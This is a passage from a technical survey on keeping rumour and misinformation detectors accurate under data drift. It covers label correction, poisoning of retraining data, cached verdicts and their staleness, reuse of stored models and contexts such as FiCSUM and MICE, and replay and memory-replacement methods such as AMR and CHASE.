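| Update on the latest 20% of items | 88.5% | 20.0% | 389 s |
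| Correct selected labels, retrain fully | 92.1% | 14.7% | 515 s |
| Correct selected labels, train further | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything, retrain fully | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

Further training on the corrected labels came within half a point of the complete solution in less than a fifth of the time. The method does better than those that rely on recent data or alarms because it repairs the old examples. The paper proves that if the rule is precise and the records are complete, step 2 never sets aside an item whose label has changed. In the tests, though, the method recovered only 94.6% of the affected items, so an operator should check a sample of the items it sets aside.

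Moderation policies are rarely as precise as a threshold on a payment. A change from "false" to "false or seriously misleading" requires somebody to read the posts. When a program could not fully apply a change, Lamaakal requested labels for the most uncertain items among those the change might affect. With 32 labels, the macro F1 was 89.2%, compared with 83.5% when the items were chosen at random. If a new policy affects most of the archive, selection saves little labeling, and the operator may as well relabel everything.

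### Training data that outsiders can influence

Retraining on fresh data also gives outsiders some influence over the detector, because they write many of the posts it learns from. Deliberate attempts to use this influence are called data poisoning. *Trident* (2026) describes the usual practice in malware detection, in which experts periodically label selected new samples and the operator retrains on them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) points out that such samples often come from shared platforms where anyone can upload files, so outsiders can affect the training data even if every label is correct.

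When a detector labels its own training data, each wrong label can lead to more because the detector learns from it, whereas a false label from a fact-checker affects one example. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses a malware detector's own labels to keep it up to date, warns that poisoned items can reinforce the detector's mistakes.

Neither a drift alarm nor its absence reliably shows whether data have been poisoned. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested several kinds of attack on detectors for networks of connected devices, with EDDM as the drift monitor. Few of EDDM's alarms coincided with poisoned data, and there was no clear overlap when the attack used wrong labels. The study's defence, training the model on manipulated examples in advance, did not reliably protect it against wrong labels.

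A common way to check new data before training on them is to remove items that look unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) showed that such filters are not enough by themselves. They also conflict with the purpose of retraining, since the first examples of a new pattern look unusual too. Sending unusual items to a reviewer is slower than deleting them, but it keeps the examples the detector most needs.

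Another check is to measure how each item affects training. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes a method for spam filters, Reject On Negative Impact, that does this and discards messages that do a lot of harm. The result depends on the examples used to measure harm. After a real drift, correct new labels can lower accuracy on an old test set, as the June posts about the baby-formula recall would on a test set from March. The operator therefore needs a small, current test set labeled by trusted reviewers, and can also use it to check whether a new model is better than the old one before putting it into use.

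*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) limits the damage from poisoned data without trying to identify it. The method keeps models from different periods and combines their predictions by vote, so if one of five models has learned from poisoned data, the other four can outvote it. This takes little extra training because the operator has already trained the earlier models. However, the detector adapts more slowly. If each model learns from a single period, a new kind of rumour has to appear in the training data of three of the five models before they can outvote the other two.

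## Storing old models and results for reuse

An operator who keeps earlier models can also use them one at a time, bringing back whichever fits the current stream. A cache of models or example sets helps a detector recover when an old pattern returns, perhaps after months. A cache of verdicts instead saves computation when near-identical posts arrive close together, and its entries can go out of date within hours.

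### Reusing a verdict for a similar post

The simplest verdict cache reuses a result only when a new item exactly matches a stored one. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes DIY-MOD, a tool that filters social media posts according to each user's sensitivities. The first user who encounters a viral Reddit post triggers the full processing, and later users with the same filter settings get the stored result. With exact matching, one post never gets another post's result, but changing a single character prevents a match.

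A similarity-based cache turns each post into a vector and finds the nearest stored vector. If their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the cache returns the stored verdict without running the detector. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) compared pairs of texts in several datasets and found a median similarity of about 0.82 for duplicates and 0.62 for other pairs. In a typical dataset, a threshold of 0.82 would miss half the duplicates, while a lower threshold would accept more pairs that are not duplicates.

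Two similar texts can also need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of questions about pausing and cancelling a subscription. Among rumours, "the city has confirmed that the tap water is unsafe" and "the city has denied that the tap water is unsafe" differ by one word and need opposite verdicts. On two public collections totalling about 210,000 questions, a loose fixed similarity threshold led to wrong answers for 11% to 34% of all requests. These figures are somewhat too high, because a blinded human check found errors in the collections' labels.

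Xin and Abouelseoud then added a verifier, a second model that checks whether a stored answer fits the new question. The cache reuses the answer without a check when similarity is above 0.97 and runs the full model when it is below a lower limit. The verifier decides the cases in between. A perfect verifier would raise the share of requests the cache could answer by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. A small ready-made verifier gained at most 3.1 points on one collection and made results worse on the other. After further training on examples from each collection, it beat a fixed threshold at all 18 settings compared.

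Drift can also affect the verifier. In customer-support messages spanning several years, the share of similar stored answers that were correct changed, and the trained verifier did more harm than good. A simple test for changes in the labels detected the problem, so a cache with a trained verifier needs its own drift monitor.

vCache, a system from 2025, instead learns a separate threshold for each stored entry from a record of when its answer was right. It never reuses an entry with fewer than six observations, two of which are artificial, so entries with few close matches are of little use. It also aims to keep errors below a chosen limit, but *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that this limit applies to disagreement with the language model, not to errors against the truth. In tests where the model itself was right only 8% to 38% of the time, 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong.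 If a detector wrongly clears the first copy of a viral rumour, a cache can clear the next 5,000 as well.

Reusing stored verdicts saves money only if the savings exceed the cost of the extra errors. If a fresh judgement costs one cent and a wrong verdict costs a dollar, reuse must add fewer than one error per 100 reused verdicts.

The tests above used questions with many possible answers, whereas a rumour detector has only two labels. If 10% of posts are rumours, two posts picked at random have the same correct label 82% of the time, so many mismatches would do no harm. Harmful mismatches are likely to involve a rumour and its correction. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) reject a match if one text names a person, product or other entity that the other does not. This rule blocked 15 of 20 misleading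 pairs that similarity alone would have accepted. It would not separate the two tap-water posts, because they name the same things.

### How stored verdicts go stale

A correct verdict can become wrong while cached. When the manufacturer recalled the baby formula in June, the March verdict of "rumour" became false, but the June posts would still have matched it perfectly. A detector with access to current evidence might have judged those posts correctly, but the detector does not run after a cache hit.

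*TrajectoryDB* (2026), which proposes a database for AI agents' records, lists other changes that can invalidate a stored judgement, including a new judging model and a new criterion. It suggests storing such conditions with each result so that the system can refresh only the results a change affects. A moderation system could likewise store the detector's version and the labelling rule with every verdict, then recompute the affected verdicts after retraining or a policy change.

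No version number changes when the facts do. Mansoor and colleagues therefore estimate the risk from a stored answer's age. They collected web pages for about 8,000 questions, fetched the pages again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days, and used the changes to fit a half-life h for each kind of fact. After a time t, their basic model gives the probability that a stored answer is stale as

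P(stale) = 1 − 2^(−1.5 × t/h).

They use a factor of 1.5 because they assume answers go stale faster than individual pages. The cache reuses an answer only if this probability is at most 10%. The formula gives the last column of the table.

| Kind of fact | Half-life | Longest reuse of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 54 hours |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 39 hours |
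| News and finance | 15 hours | 91 minutes |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |

These limits are cautious because any change to a page's main text counted as staleness, even a new view counter. A small language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 such changes affected the answer.

In a test 24 hours after the first collection, a cache with a fixed expiry time for each kind of fact based 14.9% of its hits on pages that had changed. The figure was 7.2% for vCache, 3.3% for the age formula and 0.1% for a version that replaced the formula with a small neural network. vCache avoided 47% of web searches, while the two versions with a risk estimate avoided 97% to 98%. But those two versions often reused only the list of relevant pages and wrote a new answer, so they avoided a smaller share of language model calls than of web searches.

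A half-life is an average over many facts, and a single verdict can become wrong suddenly, as the baby-formula verdict did after three months. When a fact-checker revises a verdict, the operator should therefore delete the cached verdicts based on it, whatever their age.

Reusing stored results can be worse than having no cache if a change goes unnoticed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) tested AI agents that reuse stored results for reworded tasks. Before an unannounced change in their environment, agents that retrieved stored results had an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for agents without a memory. After the change, accuracy fell to 0.26 for the agents that retrieved stored results and 0.73 for those without a memory. Agents that checked a certificate attached to each stored result before reusing it kept an accuracy of 0.80.

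An adversary could exploit a cache of past verdicts by getting a harmless post approved and then posting near-copies that contain a false claim. To catch such cases, an operator can send a random sample of cache hits to the full detector. Checking 2% of hits gives up 2% of the computation the cache saves. A rise in disagreements between stored and fresh verdicts is a sign of drift.

### Recognising a returning concept

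After a drift alarm, an operator often trains a new model. Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Recurring concept meta-learning for evolving data streams*, point out that this discards useful knowledge if the old model had learned its concept well and that concept returns. But reusing stored models requires a way to choose among them, and choosing can take a lot of time.

The error rate alone is a poor guide to which stored model to reuse, because two models that behave very differently can make the same number of mistakes on recent items. Comparing only the items' features fails when the correct labels have changed but the features have not. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (Halstead, Koh and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2021) combines both kinds of information in a "fingerprint", a list of numbers that describes a concept.

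In a simplified example from the paper, the fingerprint [0.3, 1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.2] contains a model's error rate, the means of two features and the importance of each feature to the model. The full system, FiCSUM, computes 13 statistics for each feature, and for the correct labels, predicted labels, errors and distances between errors. A stream with 20 features therefore has fingerprints of 13 × (20 + 4) = 312 numbers. FiCSUM compares fingerprints by cosine similarity, giving more weight to statistics that vary little within a concept and differ clearly between concepts.

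ADWIN monitors the similarity between the current concept's fingerprint and that of the latest 75 items. After an alarm, the system chooses a model as follows:

1. Each stored model predicts labels for the latest 75 items.
2. The system computes a fingerprint from each model's predictions and compares it with the fingerprint stored for that model.
3. It accepts a model if the similarity is within two standard deviations of that model's usual value.
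4. It reuses the accepted model with the highest similarity. If it accepts none, it starts a new model.

For instance, a model with a usual similarity of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02 qualifies if its similarity is now 0.93, but not if it is 0.80. The system chooses again 75 items later, because the first set of items may still include some from the previous concept.

Halstead and colleagues compared FiCSUM with other methods on nine datasets using kappa, an accuracy measure that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On one artificial stream, FiCSUM scored 0.83, while a Hoeffding tree that started from scratch after every alarm scored 0.57. Reuse brought no gain on two other datasets. The Adaptive Random Forest was more accurate than FiCSUM on seven of the nine datasets, but on all but one, FiCSUM was much better at tracking which concept was present. FiCSUM also took up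 to five times as long as the forest.

The study may overstate the value of reuse. In the real datasets, successive appearances of a concept shared some items. Every label also arrived immediately, and part of the fingerprint requires labels. A version that used only the features scored 0.41 on STAGGER, a stream where only the correct labels change, compared with 0.97 for the full fingerprint.

### MICE and its stored examples

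A stored model takes up memory and has to be trained first. In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead store labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. Their method, MICE (Mixture of In-Context Experts), uses TabPFN, a model trained in advance to predict the labels of new table rows from a set of labelled rows. A row could contain the features of one post. The labelled rows given to the model are its context, and replacing them changes its predictions without retraining.

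Rows arrive in batches of 100, and the labels for each batch arrive one batch later. MICE always has three contexts, made of the last 100, 300 and 1,000 labelled rows. It also builds a pool of stored contexts from older data.

To build the pool, MICE divides the stream into segments at detected changes. To detect a change, it compares the error rate on the latest one to three batches with the rate on up to five batches before them. The error rate has to rise by about 20 percentage points to trigger an alarm with 100 recent rows and 500 earlier ones, or by about 14 points with 300 recent rows. If there is no alarm, a segment closes after 500 rows. A segment cut short by a change goes into the pool only if it has at least 300 rows.

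MICE then checks whether the closed segment belongs with an existing context. It computes

added error = error on the segment with the stored context − error on the segment with the segment's own rows.

The second error is measured by predicting each half of the segment with the other half as context, because otherwise the context would contain the labels the model is predicting. If the lowest added error is at most 0.02, MICE merges the segment into the stored context that produced it and keeps the latest 1,000 rows. Suppose the model errs on 8% of the segment with the best stored context and on 7% with the segment's own rows. The added error is 0.01, so MICE merges the two. If the best stored context gave an error of 12%, the segment would become a new entry. The pool holds at most 12 contexts and drops the least recently used one to make room. It could therefore drop the context for claims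 that return once a year if 12 other contexts have been used since.

To predict a batch, MICE runs the model once with each context and combines the results. Each context's weight is proportional to

exp(−10 × loss),

where the loss is the log-loss on the last labelled batch, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A context with a loss of 0.2 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5. When an old concept returns, the matching context can therefore take over as soon as one batch of labels has arrived.

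On the real streams tested, the best context usually led the next one by only about 0.01, so chance could decide the weights. As a safeguard, MICE uses a second mixture to combine the pool's prediction with one based on the last 1,000 rows alone. It weights the two by their losses over roughly the last ten batches, so one lucky batch has less influence. Wu and colleagues prove that the total excess loss over using the recent rows alone cannot exceed 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, if each older batch counts 10% less than the one after it. This limit is loose because it allows an average excess of 0.14 per batch on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest total on 33 development streams was 0.15.

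### What recall is worth

The paper's main theoretical result is that recalling a stored context is worth the relearning it saves. Suppose a concept returns for J batches. For each batch after the first, take the accuracy with the stored context, subtract the accuracy of a model that is relearning the concept from new rows, and ignore negative differences. The average gain is

gain = (sum of these differences) / J.

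For example, the stored context might have an accuracy of 0.9, while a relearning model reaches 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over the last four batches of a five-batch return. The differences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 1.0, so the gain averaged over the five batches is 1.0/5 = 0.20. If the concept stayed for 50 batches and relearning caught up after the first five, the gain would be only 0.02. If relearning reached 0.9 after a single batch, the gain would be zero.

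The theorem has a separate term for the first batch because no labels from the returned concept are available yet. This batch can change the average by at most 1/J in either direction. The theorem also requires a stored context to contain rows from only one concept and the best context to have a clear lead.

Concepts differ greatly in how fast a model can relearn them. On artificial data, models needed 50 rows to relearn the simplest concepts and more than 1,000 for the most complex. Learning curves measured in advance roughly predicted the order of the full method's gains, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between predicted and observed gains. Before building a cache, an operator could measure such a curve by training on more and more examples of an old pattern and noting when accuracy levels off.

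Reusing stored contexts can stop helping when a context mixes data from different concepts. In tests with fixed segments of 500 rows, stored contexts raised accuracy by 3.1 points over starting afresh when the segments matched the concepts, but lowered it by 3.7 points when each change fell 200 rows into a segment. Ending segments at detected changes instead avoided most of this loss, and with this method MICE was more accurate than starting afresh on 70 of 72 new artificial streams.

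Late labels make recall less useful for rumours. The platform in the earlier example receives about 50 labels a day, each two days late. Collecting 100 posts that will be labelled would take two days, and the last of their labels would arrive two days after that. A rumour that returned for three days would be over before MICE could favour the right context. Smaller batches would make the choice faster but less reliable.

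### MICE against a longer memory

The table shows average accuracy for MICE and simpler methods. "Fresh start" empties the context whenever DDM raises an alarm, and "recent rows" always uses the last 1,000 rows. On the controlled grid, the same items return with different correct labels, so all the drift is real drift.

| Method | Controlled grid (24 streams) | Standard generators (30 streams) | Real streams (29) |
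|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 86.4% | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Fresh start | 84.1% | 94.8% | 81.5% |
| Recent rows | 61.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 67.7% | 88.0% | 73.4% |

On the grid, starting afresh scored 22 points higher than using recent rows because it removed rows with outdated labels. Reusing stored contexts added about two more points. On the standard generators, reuse could add almost nothing because the model could relearn their concepts from about 200 rows.

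On the real streams, starting afresh lowered accuracy. MICE was more accurate than the recent-rows method on 24 of 29 streams and was never more than 0.23 points behind, but its average lead was only 0.58 points. Wu and colleagues had used some of these streams to develop MICE. On six later, held-out segments, it was still ahead, with 85.3% accuracy against 85.1%. On nine segments of ransomware payments and network intrusions, the two methods were nearly equal, at 98.59% and 98.57%.

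A longer window is a strong alternative to reuse. When Wu and colleagues let the model read the last 3,000 rows, it was more accurate than MICE with fixed segments on 21 of the 29 real streams and needed about 2.5 times less computation. MICE's average accuracy was 0.31 points higher because it did much better on five streams with sharp drift. It led by 6.9 points on Rialto, which has a daily cycle, and by 3.3 to 5.5 points on four streams of insect wingbeats. These figures imply that it trailed by an average of more than half a point on the other 24.

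An operator should therefore try a longer window before building a pool of old contexts. The pool is more promising when patterns return after a long absence, their correct labels conflict with recent ones, and relearning them takes many examples. None of the streams contained misinformation, so nobody has measured how often rumours meet these conditions.

### When a pattern appears for the first time

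Neither kind of cache helps with a pattern it has never stored. A verdict cache finds no match, so the detector has to judge the post itself. In Wu and colleagues' theorem, a concept that appears for the first time has no stored rows, and the gain is zero. The cache in Nguyen and colleagues' system, which stores examples around typical rumours, has the same limit. An old context can still help if the new pattern resembles an old one closely enough, but then the model already has useful examples of it.

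A cache that accepts loose matches can make a new rumour harder to notice when it first appears. If the rumour is similar enough to an old harmless post, the cache returns the old verdict, and the detector never processes the first examples.

A pattern's first appearance does not always leave stored data to reuse when the pattern returns. MICE stores a segment only if it has at least 300 labelled rows, which the platform described above would need six days to collect. If the pattern disappears sooner, its rows may never enter the pool, or may end up in a context made up mostly of other data.

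### A detector that tries to anticipate change

*Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DAEDCMD, a system for judging posts and articles that contain text and images. It combines stored knowledge with a forecast. It is added to an existing detector to address catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old events when a model trains on new ones.

DAEDCMD keeps separate sets of parameters, called experts, for different events, so that training on one event interferes less with what the model learned from another. It creates an expert only if the new data differ enough from earlier data. To test this, it compares each existing expert with a new one on how well they predict the labels and reconstruct the items' features. A shared expert changes slowly and retains what the events have in common.

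The system forecasts the features of false items only. For each period, it calculates the mean of these features and their covariance, which measures how they vary together. It fits a differential equation to the changes in these values, uses it to predict a future distribution, and draws a sample of features from that distribution. The detector uses this sample together with the item's own features.

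Wang and colleagues tested the system on GossipCop (12,840 English articles about celebrities), Weibo (9,528 Chinese posts) and Twitter (13,924 posts with only 514 different images). They clustered each dataset into four groups of events and trained on one group after another. The table shows accuracy with GAMED, the most recent of the six detectors they tried. EWC protects the parameters that mattered most for earlier events, replay mixes stored examples into the training data, and LoRAMoE trains separate experts without a forecast.

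| Version | GossipCop | Weibo | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMED alone | 84.3% | 87.3% | 61.9% |
| With EWC | 84.5% | 88.5% | 64.7% |
| With replay | 84.7% | 87.9% | 64.2% |
| With LoRAMoE | 84.8% | 88.5% | 63.9% |
| With DAEDCMD | 86.2% | 89.9% | 67.2% |
| DAEDCMD without the forecast | 85.2% | 89.0% | 65.5% |
| DAEDCMD without the shared expert | 85.6% | 89.4% | 66.4% |
| DAEDCMD with a fixed set of four experts | 85.6% | 89.3% | 66.2% |

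DAEDCMD raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.3 points over GAMED alone, and the gains were similar with the other five detectors. It also forgot less. On GossipCop, accuracy on the first group of events had fallen 6.8 points by the end of training, compared with 9.0 for LoRAMoE, 9.5 for replay and 12.6 for EWC. Training took 0.96 to 1.08 times as long as training the detector alone.

Removing the forecast lowered accuracy the most on all three datasets, which suggests that the forecast helps. But the differences between the reduced versions are small compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was up to 1.7 points on Twitter. The forecast also had only four groups to learn from. These were clusters of events rather than calendar periods, and the system treated each group's position in the training order as its time, so the test does not show that the method can predict how misinformation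 will change over the coming months.

DAEDCMD stores a separate expert for each event, but the paper's formula has no step for retrieving an older expert when its event returns. Under that formula, the detector judges every item by combining the shared expert with the most recent event's expert.

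## Choosing which stored examples to replace

A store of past examples usually has a size limit, if only because a detector that compares each new post with the stored ones slows down as the store grows. Once the store is full, a new example must replace an old one or be left out. The rumour system's swap rule admits hardly any new examples, and MICE drops its least recently used context. Simpler rules are more common, and they differ mainly in how fast they discard old examples.

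### What each rule keeps after a drift

Suppose a store has room for 1,000 labelled posts. The detector receives 100,000 posts from one concept and, after a drift, 5,000 from another. For simplicity, every post gets its label immediately, and 2% of posts are rumours in both periods.

A first-in-first-out store always drops its oldest post, so it now holds only the latest 1,000 posts, all from the new concept. It has lost the first 4,000 posts of the new concept and every post from the old one, including any rumours that may return next year.

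Reservoir sampling, which Jeffrey Vitter analysed in 1985, gives every post so far the same chance of being in the store. Post number n enters with probability 1,000/n and replaces a stored post chosen at random, so the first post after the drift has a 1% chance of getting in. After all 105,000 posts, about 48 of the 1,000 stored posts (5,000/105,000, or 4.8%) come from the new concept, and only about one of those is a rumour. The store still represents the old concept well but leaves out most of the recent posts. New posts would make up half the store only after another 95,000 had arrived.

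Random replacement stores every new post and drops an existing one at random. In a store of 1,000 posts, an old post remains after 5,000 arrivals with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^5,000, or 0.7%. Old posts disappear more gradually than with first-in-first-out. After 1,000 arrivals, random replacement still has 37% of them on average, while first-in-first-out has none.

Class-balanced storage reserves places for each label, for instance 500 for rumours and 500 for non-rumours. It still needs one of the other rules to determine which example to replace within each class.

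| Rule | Posts from the old concept | Posts from the new concept | Rumours among the new posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Reservoir sampling | 952 | 48 | 1 |
| Random replacement | 7 | 993 | 20 |
| Class-balanced, reservoir in each class | 952 | 48 | 24 |
| Class-balanced, first-in-first-out in each class | 400 | 600 | 100 |

Balancing helps most with rare rumours, but rumours then make up half the store and only 2% of the stream, so a detector trained on the store will flag too many posts unless the operator adjusts its threshold. In the last row, the store's rumours are also mostly old while its non-rumours are all new, so words that date a post could reveal its label, as in some of the rumour benchmarks.

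None of these rules depends on whether the data has changed. Another approach is to wait for a drift alarm and then remove the examples that the drift has made outdated.

### When old examples help and when they get in the way

In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) tested replay on images of handwritten digits under virtual and real drift. The store held 500 images, and each training step combined ten new images with ten stored ones.

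In the virtual-drift test, a small neural network had to tell odd digits from even ones. It received images of two digits, then of two others, until it had seen all ten. In the real-drift test, all ten digits appeared throughout, but the question changed. The network had to decide whether a digit was even, then whether it was above 4, a multiple of three, prime, or between 2 and 5.

Under virtual drift, the network's average kappa on everything learned so far was 0.94 with replay and 0.46 without a store. Replay made the network only slightly worse at judging each new pair of digits as it arrived.

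Under real drift, the averages were 0.27 and 0.24. Both are low because a single model cannot give two different answers for the same image, but an operator would not want the old answers anyway. More seriously, replay kept the network from learning the current question. A stored 8 labeled "yes" because it is even contradicts new 8s labeled "no" because 8 is not a multiple of three.

The Adaptive Random Forest, which monitors for drift and stores no examples, adapted quickly in both tests but forgot earlier concepts. Its average kappa under virtual drift was 0.40. The tests were easier than a real stream in one respect, because the networks were given the boundaries between concepts instead of having to detect them.

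### Replay across three crises

Misinformation about a new crisis is often closer to virtual drift, because a false claim about vaccines stays false when an election begins. Lodhi and Tariq tested replay in such a case in *Continual Learning for Resilient Multimodal Misinformation Detection Across Sequential Crisis Events*, a paper for a 2026 AAAI symposium. They trained a detector for posts with text and images, first on COVID-19 misinformation, then on social and political misinformation, and finally on the credibility of posts about disasters.

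The store kept 500 examples from each earlier crisis, split evenly between the two labels. During training on a new crisis, 30% of each batch came from the store. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning, which used only examples from the current crisis. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier crises.

| Method | Passes over the training data | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
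|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 72.5% | 12.6 points |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 69.3% | 16.1 points |
| Replay | 3 | 85.1% | 0.2 points |
| Replay | 5 | 84.4% | 0.7 points |

Longer training made fine-tuning worse because the detector adapted more closely to the latest crisis. Replay also kept the detector's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. Most of the lasting information was in the text. With replay, a text-only detector reached 84.1%, while an image-only one reached 52.7% and lost 10.3 points to forgetting.

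These results support keeping old examples, but they give little guidance on which ones to drop, because the store grew with each crisis and never had to discard any. A store limited to 1,000 examples would hold an average of 50 per crisis after twenty crises. Lodhi and Tariq also favoured examples with a high loss when filling the store. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss too, so over a long stream they could fill the store.

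### Clearing out a class after drift

Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR) replaces stored examples only after it detects drift, and only in the classes that have changed. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, designed it for image classifiers that learn new classes while old ones reappear in a different form. The paper came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. When a known class returns, the method works as follows:

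1. Run a fixed, pretrained network on the stored images of the class and on the new ones, and measure how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.
3. If they differ significantly, delete every stored image of that class.
4. Fill the empty places with new labelled images of the same class.
5. Train the classifier on the current data and the updated store.

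The stored examples of all other classes stay where they are.

The argument for deleting the outdated examples concerns the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. Let G_new be the average push from new examples of the changed class and G_old the push from outdated ones. If a share α of the stored examples is up to date, and the store has the same weight as the current data, the total push is

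G = (1 + α) × G_new + (1 − α) × G_old.

In the worst case, the two pushes are equal and opposite, and the total shrinks to 2α × G_new. With the reservoir from the earlier example, α is 0.048, so the total push is less than a tenth of what the new examples would provide alone. This matches the trouble replay had with the changing questions about digits. Replacing all the outdated examples raises α to 1 and removes the conflict.

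Ashrafee and colleagues also estimate how slowly reservoir sampling replaces outdated examples, but their formula assumes that every new example enters the store, which describes random replacement, not reservoir sampling. In the earlier example, the formula gives 99% of the old posts replaced, but the true figure for a reservoir is about 5%, which strengthens the case for AMR.

The main experiments used standard image collections and created drift by scrambling the images of known classes. The table shows final accuracy after two drifts, with plain replay and a store of 5,000 images. Full relearning trains on a complete new set of labelled images for the changed classes.

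| Dataset | No drift | Drift, store left alone | Drift, AMR | Drift, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.6% | 58.8% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.2% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.9% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.9% | 8.3% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

AMR did slightly better than full relearning in all four cases. On Fashion-MNIST, both also did much better than the classifier that never faced drift, so they must do more than repair the damage from drift. Both give the classifier fresh examples of old classes late in training, which probably also reduces ordinary forgetting.

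The results were less favourable with small stores and some other replay methods. With a store of 500 images and a replay method called SER, AMR scored 48.7% on CIFAR-10 after two drifts, compared with 59.6% for full relearning. On Tiny ImageNet, the same combination scored 7.3%, below the 10.7% for leaving the store unchanged. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a store of 500 has room for only two or three images of each.

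Drift also did more harm with a larger store when nobody updated the stored examples. On CIFAR-10, two drifts lowered plain replay's score by 5 points with 500 stored images and by 30 points with 5,000. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a larger store reinforces the outdated features for longer.

AMR reportedly reduces the need for labels and computation by orders of magnitude. The reduction in labels depends on the size of the store. If four CIFAR-10 classes change, full relearning can use all 20,000 of their training images, while AMR needs at most one new label per stored example. With 500 stored examples, that is at most 2.5% of the labels used in full relearning; with 5,000, it is at most 25%. AMR's drift check compares items class by class, so on a stream of posts it could not run until labels arrived.

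Natural changes were harder to detect. In photographs from 2004–2005 and 2012–2014, the uncertainty test found only about half the drifts. Ashrafee and colleagues replaced it with maximum mean discrepancy on image features, which found nearly all of them. With plain replay, AMR then reached 51.5%, compared with 47.5% for full relearning and 44.3% for leaving the stored examples unchanged. With another replay method, full relearning reached 59.3% and AMR reached 53.0%.

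If AMR were applied directly to rumours, a change in health rumours would make it delete the stored election rumours too, because "rumour" is a single class that covers many unrelated stories. Ashrafee and colleagues warn that full replacement can discard variants that are still relevant. An operator could reduce this risk by storing examples in clusters of similar rumours and clearing only the cluster that changed.

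### Accounts whose label changes

A stored example can stay correct even after the account it describes changes. Suppose a fraudster takes over an account that has behaved normally for two years. The account's old posts are still good examples of normal behaviour, so deleting them would waste training data, but they are now misleading evidence about this account. The rumour detector that compares each account with its own history has a related problem, because as the fraudster keeps posting, the new behaviour fills that history and stops looking unusual.

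*Chasing Label Shifters* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies "shifters", which are nodes in an evolving graph whose labels differ from the previous period. One dataset is a graph of 6,091 social media users, with links between those who engaged with the same articles from GossipCop. A user's label for a week depends on whether more than half of the articles they engaged with were fabricated, and about 4% of labels change from one week to the next. The other datasets cover researchers who change fields and listeners who change their favourite genre.

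All seven graph neural networks tested were less accurate on nodes whose labels had changed than on stable nodes, by up to 50 percentage points. The errors usually repeated the old label. When the labels were five music genres, up to 76% of a network's errors on the changed nodes repeated the old label, compared with 25% if the errors were random.

This happens because these networks rely heavily on a node's neighbours. If 18 of a hijacked account's 20 neighbours are still ordinary users, the account's vector stays close to those of ordinary users. Kim and colleagues call this "embedding inertia". It was strongest for nodes whose neighbours had mostly shared their old label but did not yet share their new one.

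CHASE keeps the history and adds a signal for when it may be unreliable. During training, it pushes the vectors of nodes that have changed class towards the centre of their new class, and pushes harder when few neighbours share the new label. A second component estimates the probability that a node has just changed class, using changes in its own features and those of its neighbours. The final classifier receives this probability, the previous prediction and the node's own features, with no neighbour information mixed into them. CHASE needs no new labels once it is in use.

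The table shows accuracy on GossipCop users for three of the seven networks.

| Network | Shifters | Shifters with CHASE | Stable users | Stable users with CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-SE | 41.0% | 69.3% | 84.2% | 86.8% |
| GCN-GRU | 58.2% | 70.1% | 78.3% | 87.7% |
| EvolveGCN | 70.0% | 72.3% | 88.1% | 87.4% |

CHASE improved accuracy on shifters for every network and dataset, but only slightly for the network that was already best on GossipCop. When Kim and colleagues added the components to GCN-GRU one at a time, the estimated probability of change brought the largest improvement.

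Slides for a talk, KAIST's *Chasing Label Shifters*, apply the idea to fraud and compromised accounts, but the paper tests neither. Hijacked accounts may be harder to recognise than GossipCop users. In GossipCop, a user's features for a week are the average of that week's article vectors, and the label depends on the same articles, so the features contain direct evidence of the change. A fraudster, however, can imitate the account's earlier behaviour. CHASE also treats a change as all or nothing, so it does not respond to an account drifting slowly towards the threshold.

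### Stores that a language model reads

Like MICE, a detector built on a large language model can use stored examples without training on them. It retrieves the fact-checks or labelled posts most similar to a new post and includes them in the prompt that asks the model to judge that post.

An operator updates such a detector by editing the store, without changing the model's parameters. A fact-check can affect the verdict on a post a minute after it is published. Correcting a wrong label takes effect just as fast, whereas a trained detector may keep the effect of the error until the next retraining.

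The store can also be much larger, because the model reads only a few entries at a time. The limit is now the size of the prompt, so ranking entries matters more than deleting them. For the baby-formula claim, a search by similarity might return both the March fact-check and the June recall notice, or only the fact-check. Preferring the newest entry to fix this can make retrieval worse.

### Why the newest item is often the wrong one

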